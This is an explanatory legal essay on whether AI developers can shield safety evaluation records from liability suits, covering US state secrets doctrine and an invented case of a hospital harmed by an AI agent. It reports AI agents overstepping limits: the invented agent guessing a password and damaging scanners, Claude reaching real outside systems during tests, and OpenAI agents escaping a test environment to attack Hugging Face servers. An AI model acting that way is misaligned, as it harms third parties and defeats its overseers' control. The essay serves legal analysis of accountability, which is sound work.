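# Can AI developers withhold safety evidence from liability suits, and would courts check their secrecy claims?

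## What safety records a plaintiff needs and how a secrecy claim can block them

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous behavior and keep records of what they find. These evaluation records are the developer's or tester's documents on what a model can do and how it misbehaves, including test results, incident logs and staff messages about them. When someone harmed by a model sues, the records are often the best evidence of what the developer knew. Under US law, developers can try to withhold them by relying on trade secret protection, lawyer-client confidentiality or some protections for safety reports. The US government can also assert its own state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security.

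Only the government, not a developer, can claim the state secrets privilege, and it has to meet a test that the Supreme Court set in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. A developer can mostly claim commercial secrecy, which usually limits who sees a document without taking it out of the case. The opposing lawyers read it under a court order, and the public does not see it. Lawyer-client confidentiality does keep documents out, but it protects communications and not the facts behind them. The serious risk to a plaintiff is that the government steps in and successfully claims its privilege, which prevents anyone from using the evidence and sometimes ends the lawsuit.

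### A hospital sues

An invented case makes the rules easier to follow. A logistics firm sets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to collect delivery schedules. The agent guesses a password on a hospital's network, goes in to look for the schedules, and damages the hospital's scanners on the way. The hospital never bought anything from the developer. It sues the developer for negligence and for selling a defective product, and its lawyers ask for five records:

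1. the developer's own pre-release test, in which the agent broke into computers outside its task in 6 of 200 runs;
2. the model's score on a classified government benchmark of hacking ability;
3. staff emails about that score, including an engineer's proposal to stop the agent from guessing passwords and a manager's reply that the change would delay the launch;
4. an outside evaluator's unredacted report, whose public version omits the pages on how often the developer's monitoring missed such behavior;
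5. a review of the incident that the developer's lawyers ordered the next morning.

To win in negligence, the hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the damage. Reasonable care depends on what the developer could foresee, so the pre-release test is important evidence. If an agent broke into other people's computers in 3% of trial runs, its developer could expect more break-ins once thousands of customers were running it. The developer will answer that the test was artificial, or that it used an older version with the safeguards off. That may be true, but the hospital can't check it from a one-line summary in a safety report. It needs the full test record, including the settings and transcripts.

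A product liability claim depends more on the product than on the developer's conduct. In many states, a plaintiff who challenges a design has to show that a feasible change would have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost. This is hard for an outsider to show about an AI model, since only the developer can retrain the model or test a different safeguard on it. The engineer's email gives the hospital most of the evidence it needs on this point. A claim that the developer should have warned its customers, however, depends on what the developer knew. The emails are better evidence of that than the score itself, because they show that particular people had read the score before launch and understood that the agent was good at hacking. This also matters for punitive damages, which courts generally reserve for defendants who knew of a risk and disregarded it.

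The evaluator's report would show that someone outside the company had told the developer about the monitoring problem. The incident review is evidence about causation, specifically which safeguard failed and whether the proposed fix would have stopped the agent.

The hospital has to allege enough facts in its complaint to survive a motion to dismiss, and it may have to do so before it sees any internal documents. At that stage it has only what the developer, the evaluators and the press have published.

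### The opponent, the jury and the public

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence on request. The hospital can ask for reports, chat messages and raw logs, including material that no jury will ever see, as long as the material bears on a claim or defense and the burden of producing it is proportionate to the case. The hospital can also subpoena outsiders, so it can demand the evaluator's copy of a report as well as the developer's.

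A privilege is a legal right to keep relevant evidence out of a lawsuit. An absolute privilege applies no matter how badly the other side needs the evidence, while a court can override a qualified one if the need is great enough. A party claiming a privilege normally has to identify the documents and give its grounds, and the opponent can ask the judge to reject the claim. The judge may then read the disputed documents privately (in camera review) or rule on a written description alone.

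Two other tools limit who can read the evidence but keep it in the case. A protective order lets the other side see confidential evidence but limits who may read it and how they may use it. A strict order might let the hospital's outside lawyers and two experts read the pre-release test on a computer with no internet connection, but bar the hospital's executives from seeing it. Sealing keeps court filings from the public, though the parties may still have them.

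Much of the confusion about secrecy in lawsuits comes from treating three questions as one.

| | May the opponent see it? | May the jury see it? | May the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective order | Yes, within limits | Yes, if the rules of evidence allow it | Usually not while the parties only exchange it |
| Sealing | Yes | Yes, if the rules of evidence allow it | Not unless a judge unseals it |
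| Successful privilege claim | No | No | Not through the lawsuit |

Whether the opposing lawyers, the jury and the public may see a document are separate questions. A judge might let the hospital's lawyers have an alarming email but keep it from the jury because it would inflame jurors more than inform them. A jury can also see a sealed exhibit that reporters may not copy. The public's claim to access gets stronger as a case proceeds. The two sides can generally keep documents confidential if they only exchange them in discovery. Once a party files a document to support a motion that could decide the case, courts presume that the public may read it, and whoever wants it sealed has to give specific reasons.

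A developer may be justified in keeping a document from the public but not from the plaintiff. For example, a description of how to get past a model's safeguards is a good candidate for sealing, but the developer needs a further reason to withhold it from lawyers whom the court can punish for leaking it.

### The records exist, and the public often gets a cut version

The hospital is invented, but documents from 2026 describe records much like those it requests, most clearly incident logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about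 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what a model did in each run. The scan missed a set of transcripts that the company came across in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and that set included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

A developer can search its logs in good faith and still miss the transcript that matters, so it is risky for a plaintiff's lawyer to accept the developer's own list of relevant incidents. The models in these tests also ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with released versions, and the hospital should expect the developer to make the same point about its pre-release test.

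Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of the nonprofit's suit against four federal agencies for documents on the government's AI review program, describes a larger incident at OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report in August. Two evaluators it had invited in, METR and Redwood Research, used about 1,300 agent transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Protect Democracy cites this as an example of prompt disclosure, and six weeks is quick by the standards of most industries. A plaintiff would still want the transcripts and the drafts of the report. If lawyers had ordered the investigation, as they did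 in the hospital's case, the drafts and interview notes could be much harder to get.

The classified benchmark score is the most speculative of the five records. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directed agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", its term for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The benchmarks are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what a score looks like or how freely a developer's staff may write about it.

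The evidence about redaction is much better. Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the dangers its models pose. It released the August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), in redacted form, while METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, read a private version. METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is based on that private version alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but cut nothing from it. The Risk Report has an appendix on how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models, including evaluations of that monitoring. A hospital that says monitoring should have caught the agent would ask for the unredacted version of such a report.

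Two weeks later, Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), cutting most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which a lawyer could turn into a discovery request with very little editing.

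The subject there was how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which would matter little to a hospital, but it would matter more that the public version sounded more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, compares the two versions of the August report. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just under two and added that the speedup had plausibly exceeded that factor. The two statements are consistent, but the private one expresses more doubt, and a plaintiff tries to prove that kind of doubt when the developer's knowledge is in dispute. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed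 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Evaluators also receive more than a report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions from that earlier round. Such access can expose plain errors. Reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion based on other evidence, but said that the report had not established it.

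OpenAI's terms are similar. In November, it announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can see the evaluator's report before release and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which should interest any plaintiff because board members will have received an unredacted copy.

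Apollo Research negotiated a limit on the redactions OpenAI can request. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In practice, it may be hard to separate confidential information from unfavorable findings. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

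The developers' reasons for secrecy are not frivolous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are reasons to keep material from the public and from competitors, but they give little reason to withhold it from a hospital's lawyers who are bound by a protective order.

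A plaintiff can request internal staff messages that the evaluators might never see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read Slack, its employees' internal messaging system. Relevant Slack messages are as open to a discovery request as any email, so the hospital can ask for the staff discussion of the benchmark score.

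The redaction terms would not stop the hospital either, because they are contracts about publication, and a private promise of confidentiality does not create a privilege. If the hospital subpoenas the evaluator's full report, the developer can object that it contains trade secrets, and courts usually respond with a protective order. But if a redacted page repeated the government's benchmark score, the government could try to keep that page out of the case even if the developer were willing to hand it over and the judge were willing to order it.

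## Who can claim the state secrets privilege and what the judge must decide

To keep that page out of the hospital's case, the government would have to convince a judge of a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The judge may decide without reading the page. These rules come from a lawsuit over a plane crash, and information about the crash that came out fifty years later is one of the main reasons people distrust them.

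### The crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, an Air Force B-29 bomber took off with four civilian observers aboard to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire in flight and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew members and three of the civilians. The civilians' widows sued under the Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence much as they would sue a private person. They asked for the Air Force's accident investigation report and the surviving crew members' statements to investigators.

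The Air Force first relied on its own regulation, which kept accident reports from outsiders unless the Secretary of the Air Force approved their release. The trial judge rejected this because Congress, by making the government liable like a private person, had given up any privilege based merely on the government's control of its own files. The Secretary, Thomas Finletter, then filed a formal claim of privilege, which described the flight as a secret mission. The Air Force's top lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the material would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He also offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three survivors at the government's expense. The survivors could reread their statements beforehand and testify about anything that was not classified.

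The judge ordered the government to bring him the documents so he could decide whether they contained anything privileged. The government refused to show them even to him. He then treated the Air Force's negligence as proved, a standard penalty for defying a discovery order. After a hearing on damages, he entered judgment for the widows. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, affirmed.

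The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that judgment by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Chief Justice Fred Vinson's majority opinion avoided both sides' broad arguments. The government had argued that department heads could withhold any document from judges if they thought this was in the public interest, and the widows had argued that the Tort Claims Act waived any such power. Vinson wrote that discovery covers only material that is "not privileged" and that Finletter had properly claimed a long-established privilege for military secrets, so the trial judge had no basis for penalizing the refusal. The case went back to the trial court, where the widows settled for about $170,000, or 75% of the original award.

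### What the government must show

The state secrets privilege belongs to the government alone, so a private party can neither claim nor waive it. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022), a report for Congress, explains that when the government is not a party to a lawsuit, it has to intervene, or enter the suit from outside, to claim the privilege. It can do so at any stage, even before discovery begins. The report adds that government contractors seem to have tried to invoke the privilege on their own.

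The head of the department that controls the information must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. This requirement is meant to stop officials from using the privilege casually, but a written statement from the right official usually satisfies it. Courts have even excused the lack of a formal claim. In a 1979 case about a cryptographic device, nobody had formally claimed the privilege, but an appeals court blocked discovery after the director of the National Security Agency swore that disclosure would be a crime.

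The judge then has to decide whether the claim is justified, which is hard because a full inquiry could expose the secret. The U.S. Supreme Court borrowed its solution from the privilege against self-incrimination. A witness who refuses to answer a question because the answer might be incriminating does not have to prove it by answering. The judge decides from the question and the setting whether the fear is reasonable. Similarly, the government has to satisfy the judge, from all the circumstances, that there is a "reasonable danger" of exposing military matters that should stay secret. If it does this without producing the evidence, the judge should not insist on seeing it, even alone in chambers.

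Vinson's use of the test shows how little the government may need to show. He reasoned that air power was vital to national defense and that new electronics made it more effective. Because this plane was testing secret electronics, he concluded that there was a reasonable danger the accident report would mention them. No judge at any level had read the report. Vinson also wrote of a "reasonable possibility" that military secrets were involved, which sounds easier to establish than a reasonable danger.

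The more a plaintiff needs the evidence, the further a judge should probe the secrecy claim. If the need is strong, the judge should not accept the claim lightly and may demand to see the document. If the need is doubtful, a formal claim made in plausible circumstances is enough. The widows' need looked weak because they had turned down the chance to question the survivors. Vinson added that nothing connected the secret equipment with the accident, so they should have been able to prove its cause without touching on any secret. That is a strange reason to withhold the whole report, because if the equipment had nothing to do with the fire, a judge could probably have cut the references to it and given the widows the rest.

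The hospital's lawyers should therefore accept every substitute the government or the developer offers, such as a chance to question the engineers who worked on the agent, so that they can say precisely what is still missing. In *Halkin v. Helms*, a 1978 surveillance case that Elsea and Liu cite, an appeals court approved in camera review because the plaintiffs' suit depended on the information. However, judges do not always examine the evidence, even when a suit depends on it.

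A litigant's need for the evidence affects only how closely the judge examines the privilege claim. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege is absolute. Even the "most compelling necessity" cannot overcome it, and neither can an offer to read the evidence under a protective order.

The widows had argued that the government should be penalized for withholding evidence, as it is in criminal cases, where prosecutors who withhold evidence that matters to the defense may have to let the defendant go. The Court rejected this argument, reasoning that the government chooses to bring a prosecution but can be sued only on terms it has consented to. This reasoning fits the hospital's case poorly, because a private developer has no such immunity. It does not explain why the government's secret should disadvantage the hospital rather than the developer.

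### When the whole subject is secret

An older rule, now called the Totten bar, stops some lawsuits before anyone argues about evidence. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a man who had spied for the Union during the Civil War sued for the pay he had been promised. The Supreme Court threw the case out because both sides had agreed to keep the arrangement secret, and a suit to enforce it would reveal it. The Court applied the rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005) to people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War.

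In principle, a successful *Reynolds* claim removes only particular evidence and the case continues without it, while the Totten bar ends the whole case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Court relied on *Totten* in a dispute over a defense contract involving stealth technology. The contractor had a plausible defense that nobody could litigate without revealing secrets, so the Court left both sides where they had stood before the suit. Elsea and Liu read this as an extension of the Totten bar beyond espionage. Courts can also dismiss a suit after a *Reynolds* claim if it cannot continue safely without the missing evidence.

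*Totten* itself is unlikely to bar the hospital's suit. The hospital's scanners are broken, it knows that an AI agent got into its network, and neither fact is secret. *Totten* would be much more likely to bar a suit over a classified contract between a developer and an intelligence agency.

### What the accident report said

In early 2000, Judith Palya Loether, whose father was one of the civilians killed at Waycross, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its old accident records, and she ordered those on the crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned secret electronic gear but gave no details about it, and the rest described the negligence that caused the accident. Critics concluded that the sworn statements were false and that the Supreme Court had based its test on them. In his book on the case, *In the Name of National Security*,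 the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues that the Court would have done better to uphold the widows' award or have a judge read the report in private, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

Loether, one surviving widow and other heirs asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, and it declined in 2003. They then sued for the difference between the settlement and the original award, arguing that the government had committed fraud on the court. They lost again. Writing for a Third Circuit panel in *Herring v. United States*, Aldisert (2005) explained that fraud on the court requires clear and convincing evidence that an officer of the court intentionally committed a fraud that was aimed at the court and deceived it. The families were in effect accusing Finletter and Harmon of perjury, so they also had to show that the sworn statements had no reasonable truthful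 reading.

The case depended on what "its" referred to in Finletter's objection to disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families said it meant the secret equipment, which the report barely mentioned. The government said it meant the airplane. Aldisert found the government's reading more natural, and noted that the widows' own Supreme Court brief had read the sentence that way. On this reading, Finletter had claimed secrecy for the workings of the B-29, which an investigation of a B-29 crash was bound to describe.

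The ruling is reasonable on the question of perjury, but it supports the original claim of privilege much less than it may seem to, because the judges did not find that the report contained anything worth hiding. The Soviet Union had been flying its own copy of the B-29 since 1947, although the trial judge in *Herring* thought details of the plane's faults and their remedies could still have been useful to Soviet engineers. Even if Finletter told the truth, a broad and vague claim kept the widows from reading a document about the negligence they were trying to prove.

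In a footnote, Aldisert listed some details in the report that did concern the mission, including the name of the 3150th Electronics Squadron and the project's need for a plane that could drop bombs and operate at 20,000 feet or above. The panel did not have to decide whether these details were sensitive. He wrote that if it had, it would have owed the government some deference, because judges can hardly tell which trivial facts would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

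This is the mosaic theory, which holds that harmless-looking pieces of information can reveal a secret when an adversary puts them together. It makes judges more willing to trust intelligence agencies, and Elsea and Liu report that it has led some courts to doubt whether redaction is safe. The theory is sometimes right. For example, a foreign intelligence service might well learn something about a classified hacking benchmark by comparing a model's score on it with the developer's own tests of the same model. But the government could make the same argument about almost any technical record, including the pre-release test, which is the hospital's most important record. If a judge accepts that no outsider can tell which details matter, the judge can check very little of the government's claim.

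### Leaks and private contractors

The Supreme Court did not decide in *Reynolds* how the privilege applies when the press has already reported the secret. It addressed that question in a case about Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo detainee who says that the CIA held him at a secret site in Poland in 2002 and 2003 and brutally interrogated him there. Polish prosecutors were investigating, and Zubaydah asked a US court to order two former CIA contractors to testify and produce documents for the prosecutors. The contractors had devised the interrogation program and personally interrogated him. The government intervened and claimed the privilege.

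By then, press reports and other unofficial sources had made the Polish site widely known. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the privilege does not cover publicly known information and that private contractors cannot confirm anything on the government's behalf. Writing for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Zubaydah*, Breyer (2022) rejected both points. He reasoned that confirmation from insiders does damage that a news story does not, because foreign intelligence services rely on the CIA to keep their cooperation secret. He also found that the contractors had been so central to the program that their confirmation would amount to the CIA's own.

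Zubaydah had also suggested, in an honest effort to narrow his request, that he cared less about proving where the site was than about learning what had happened there. The Court treated this as a sign that his need for the location was not great. The legal journalist Amy Howe wrote in *Fractured majority allows government to withhold information on torture* that the decision could make the privilege easier to use in future cases.

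So a leak of the benchmark score would not necessarily help the hospital. The government could argue that a newspaper had guessed and that the developer's records would confirm the guess. The comparison with the contractors is imperfect because they had worked for the CIA and built its program, while a company whose model the government has tested may know only its own result. A court would have to decide how close the developer was to the government, and *Zubaydah* provides no test for that.

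Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. Gorsuch thought the government wanted to impede the Polish investigation and avoid, or at least delay, embarrassment over past misdeeds. "We should not let shame obscure our vision," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Middle Tennessee State University. He would have let Zubaydah ask about matters other than the location and looked for ways to keep the location out of the answers. Law & Crime's *Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor Dissent Together as SCOTUS Allows CIA 'Black Sites'* recounts that he also cited *Reynolds* as a case in which a secrecy claim had hidden the government's negligence. The critics' account of the crash therefore has some support on the Supreme Court, but lower courts have to follow the majority.

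### A statute has to mention the privilege

The next day, the Court decided whether Congress had implicitly replaced the privilege in one field. Three members of Muslim communities in Southern California claimed the FBI had paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to gather information on Muslims because of their religion. The government invoked the privilege, and the trial court dismissed nearly all the claims.

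The plaintiffs relied on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which has its own procedure for secret evidence. If the attorney general swears that an open hearing would harm national security, a judge reviews the surveillance materials in private and without the other side present (in camera and ex parte), then decides whether the surveillance was lawful. The Ninth Circuit concluded that Congress intended this procedure to replace the privilege. That was a reasonable inference, since it would make little sense to require a judge to read the evidence and also forbid the judge to look at it.

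In *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) displaces the state secrets privilege. FISA never mentions the privilege, and Justice Samuel Alito treated that silence as strong evidence that Congress had left it alone. He wrote that Congress would need at least "clear statutory language" to abolish or limit the privilege. He also saw no conflict between the two procedures, because the judge decides under FISA whether the surveillance was lawful and under the privilege whether disclosure would be harmful. Disclosure can be harmful even if the surveillance was lawful.

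Even if Congress gave people injured by an AI model a right to the developer's test results and told judges to read disputed records in private, the government could still claim the privilege over those records after *Fazaga*. A judge could still accept the claim without reading them. The argument that a general AI statute displaced the privilege would be weaker than the one about FISA, which dealt with national security secrets. To change the outcome, Congress would have to name the privilege and say what a judge must do when the government claims it, as some reform bills have tried to do. A state legislature almost certainly could not limit the federal government's privilege. Congress's power to do so might also be limited, because the government argues that the privilege rests partly on the Constitution, and the Court left that question open.

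It also left open whether the trial court had been right to dismiss the suit. In December 2024, the Ninth Circuit revived some of the claims (Berzon, 2024, *Reversal of State-Secrets Dismissal*). The court said the government had properly asserted the privilege but had not shown that losing the evidence would deprive it of a valid defense, or that continuing the case would put secrets at unacceptable risk. The government objected that this approach would have judges use privileged evidence to decide who should win, when that evidence should be excluded from the case.

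The Supreme Court did not answer that objection. On April 6, 2026, it vacated the Ninth Circuit's ruling and sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider in light of new facts. Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) reports that Monteilh had recanted and, according to the government, now says he orchestrated the lawsuit as revenge on the FBI for letting him go to prison. A plaintiff can no longer cite the 2024 ruling as binding law, although another court could still find its reasoning persuasive.

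### The Justice Department's own rules

The government also has an internal policy on when to claim the privilege. Attorney General Eric Holder issued it in 2009, after Barack Obama had suggested that the previous administration overused the privilege. Under the policy, a Justice Department committee reviews each proposed claim, and the attorney general must personally approve it. The department promised to claim the privilege only where disclosure could do significant harm, to keep each claim as narrow as possible, and never to use it to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

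These conditions are stricter than those in *Reynolds*, but their effect depended on the department's willingness to follow them. In 2014, Judge Anthony Trenga refused to dismiss, on state secrets grounds, a challenge to the no-fly list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* observed that in the five years since Holder's policy, officials were not known to have narrowed any claim as they had promised. The Intercept (2014) reported that the department had just intervened in a private defamation suit between a Greek businessman and an advocacy group.

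It is unclear whether the department still applies the policy in 2026. Even if it does, the hospital could do little with it, because an attorney general can rewrite or drop an internal policy, and a judge applying *Reynolds* decides whether disclosure is dangerous, not whether the department followed its own procedure.

The government still uses the privilege. AllSides' *Trump Admin Invokes ‘State Secrets Privilege’ to Block Release of Deportation Information* (2025) reports that the administration invoked it on March 24, 2025, in a case over the deportation of Venezuelans to El Salvador. A federal judge wanted to know more about how the administration was using a wartime power to deport them. The government replied with a nine-page filing, supported by declarations from three top officials, and told the judge he would get no further information, according to NOTUS's *Trump Officials Invoked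 the ‘State Secrets Privilege’ to Block Courts*.

A less prominent case is closer to the AI industry. By August 2026, the government had used the privilege to defeat a suit that accused it of infringing a patent and copyrighted material on object-based identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. The government was the defendant in that case and had its own liability to avoid, whereas in the hospital's suit it would have to enter a dispute between two private parties.

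## How often judges examine the withheld evidence

Critics of the state secrets privilege usually complain that judges seldom look at what the government wants to withhold and that the government nearly always wins. Alderson, in *A Survey of Solutions* (2023), calls the privilege "overused by the executive branch and under-evaluated by the judiciary". The government does seem to win most of the time. It is harder to say how often judges look, because "looking" can mean several things and many cases are never counted.

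### Three levels of checking

At the lowest level, a judge reads only the public declaration, a sworn statement from a senior official that the plaintiff can read too. Judge Anthony Trenga writes in *What Judges Say and Do in Deciding National Security Cases* (2018) that these statements typically put the secret information into broad categories, such as "sources and methods", and assert that disclosure would endanger national security. The judges in *Reynolds* had little more than such a statement. In the hospital's case, an official might swear that one page of the evaluator's report would reveal how the government measures hacking ability. The judge could tell that this claim was plausible but could not check whether it was true.

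At the next level, the judge also reads a classified declaration, which the government files under seal and the plaintiff never sees. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, did this in *El-Masri v. United States* (2007). Macedonian officials had detained Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, because they thought his passport was fake. Alderson recounts that they held him for three weeks before a CIA team took him away. He endured four months of torture after that. He was released in 2004 as a case of mistaken identity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The lie behind the secrets*.

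In El-Masri's suit, the CIA filed a public declaration and a classified one. The appeals judges read the classified declaration, relied heavily on it and upheld the dismissal of the suit. They accepted that much about the CIA's program was already public, but thought litigating the case would expose how the program worked. El-Masri had proposed special procedures for a court to hear the secret evidence behind closed doors, but the judges said *Reynolds* ruled them out.

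A classified declaration can describe the danger of disclosure in detail, but it is still one side's account of evidence the judge hasn't seen, and that account is sometimes wrong. In *Horn v. Huddle*, a trial judge found in 2009 that the government had misrepresented the basis for its secrecy claim. He said he would no longer give the government much deference and ordered that the lawyers have access to some classified information, though he later vacated the ruling.

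At the highest level of review, the judge reads the disputed evidence itself. This happened in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Bush* (2007), after the government accidentally gave a classified document to lawyers for an Islamic charity in Oregon. The charity sued, saying the document showed that the government had listened to its calls without a warrant. The government took the document back and claimed the privilege. The trial judge kept the document out of the case but allowed people who had read it to describe it from memory in sealed statements.

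Three Ninth Circuit judges then read the document themselves and agreed with the government that disclosing it would harm national security. They also barred the charity from using anyone's memory of it, so the charity could not show that it had been under surveillance. But the judges refused to treat the whole subject as secret, because officials had already said so much about the surveillance program. They sent the case back for the trial judge to consider a separate argument about FISA.

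*Al-Haramain* is a warning against expecting too much from inspection. A judge who reads a document can check whether it contains what the government says it does, and whether the sensitive part could be removed. The judge still has to predict what a foreign intelligence service could do with the information, and will probably rely on the government for that. Inspection would help the hospital most if the benchmark score were one line on a page about something else.

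Arguments about how often judges look tend to confuse the two higher levels, because lawyers use "in camera review" both for reading a secret affidavit and for reading the withheld evidence itself. In the *Fazaga* case, Laura Donohue told the Supreme Court in *Brief of Professor Laura K. Donohue as Amicus Curiae* that judges often use in camera procedures to avoid dismissing suits. Her example was *Molerio v. FBI*, a 1984 opinion by then appeals judge Antonin Scalia. But according to Trenga, the secret material Scalia's court read was an affidavit explaining why the FBI had turned down a job applicant. Judges may therefore review secret material often, as Donohue argues, and still read the actual evidence too rarely, as Alderson argues.

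### Counting the cases

There is no official count of state secrets cases, so researchers make their own, and their totals depend heavily on where they search.

The law professor Robert Chesney (2007) collected every published opinion from *Reynolds* through the end of 2006 that ruled on a claim of privilege. Trenga, citing Chesney and a later article, reports six published opinions between 1954 and 1973 (roughly one every three years), 65 between 1973 and 2001 (just over two a year), and 26 between 2002 and June 2008 (about four a year). Officials were also facing new lawsuits over surveillance and detention, so the increase alone does not show that they had become more secretive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Chesney concluded that the government's use of the privilege had not departed significantly from past practice. He did not see this as a reason to leave the law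 alone, and he was most open to reform where a plaintiff challenged the legality of the government's own conduct.

William Weaver, a professor who co-wrote a 2005 article on the privilege with Robert Pallitto, disagreed about the trend. He told National Public Radio in June 2006 that the Bush administration had used the privilege more than any other, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SEALED v. SEALED* (2006). He counted 19 to 21 assertions, "depending on how you count it".

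Even small totals from this period can be wrong. Burgess (2005), a journalist, reported that the administration had invoked the privilege in 23 cases since 2001. That figure came from a report card by a coalition of open-government groups, which later corrected it to seven for 2001 to 2005. By the corrected count, use of the privilege had not increased over earlier decades.

In *The shadow of state secrets* (2010), Donohue criticized earlier research for relying on published opinions, which show how judges ruled but not how often officials claimed the privilege. She searched court dockets, which list the filings in each case, along with pleadings, motions and records from the court that hears many contract claims against the government. She found more than 400 state secrets cases after *Reynolds*, and hundreds more in which the doctrine played a significant role.

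Her method makes the biggest difference for the years after 2001:

| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess, as corrected | 2001 to 2005 | Uses of the privilege | 7 |
| Weaver, via the Federation of American Scientists | Bush administration to June 2006 | Uses of the privilege | 19 to 21 |
| Trenga | 2002 to June 2008 | Published opinions | 26 |
| Donohue | January 2001 to January 2009 | Cases in which the government invoked the privilege | More than 100 |

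The periods differ, but not by enough to explain a jump from about 20 to more than 100. Most of the difference probably comes from searching dockets. The total also depends on whether a researcher counts cases or individual claims, since Donohue found one case where the government asserted the privilege about 245 times.

These totals don't show how likely the government is to win. *Keep It Secret, Keep It Safe* (Cassman, 2015) comes closer, with a statistical analysis of more than 300 cases. Its dataset, *State Secrets Cases* (Cassman, 2017), corrects and expands an archive at Georgetown University and removes the duplicates.

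Cassman found that the government claimed the privilege much more often after September 11, 2001, but that in cases to which it was a party, courts upheld and denied its claims at "roughly the same rate". He seems to mean the same rate as before the attacks, not that the government won half the time, because he goes on to worry about how frequently courts uphold the privilege. This is some evidence against the idea that September 11 made judges more willing to accept the government's claims, but it isn't conclusive. If officials had started making weaker claims, judges would have had to reject a larger share of them to be as strict as before.

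Courts seemed more skeptical of the privilege in Fourth Amendment cases, which concern unlawful searches and surveillance, than in most other types of case. Criminal defendants had particular trouble overcoming the privilege. Cassman saw no obvious abuse by either the government or the courts.

Cassman's finding about suits between private parties is more relevant to the hospital. Courts often ruled on state secrets questions in such suits before September 11, but mostly avoided doing so afterwards, a change he calls dramatic. A judge who can decide a suit on another ground, such as a weakness in the complaint, does not need to rule on the privilege. The hospital could therefore spend months arguing about the benchmark score and never learn whether the privilege covers it.

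The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press counted at least 81 uses of the privilege since 1953, including 19 in private suits, where the government was not a party.

### The missing cases

Every count leaves out some cases. Judges seal some rulings, and unpublished opinions make up about 80% of the federal appeals courts' caseload, as Donohue points out. Some plaintiffs also give up when the government claims the privilege or threatens to.

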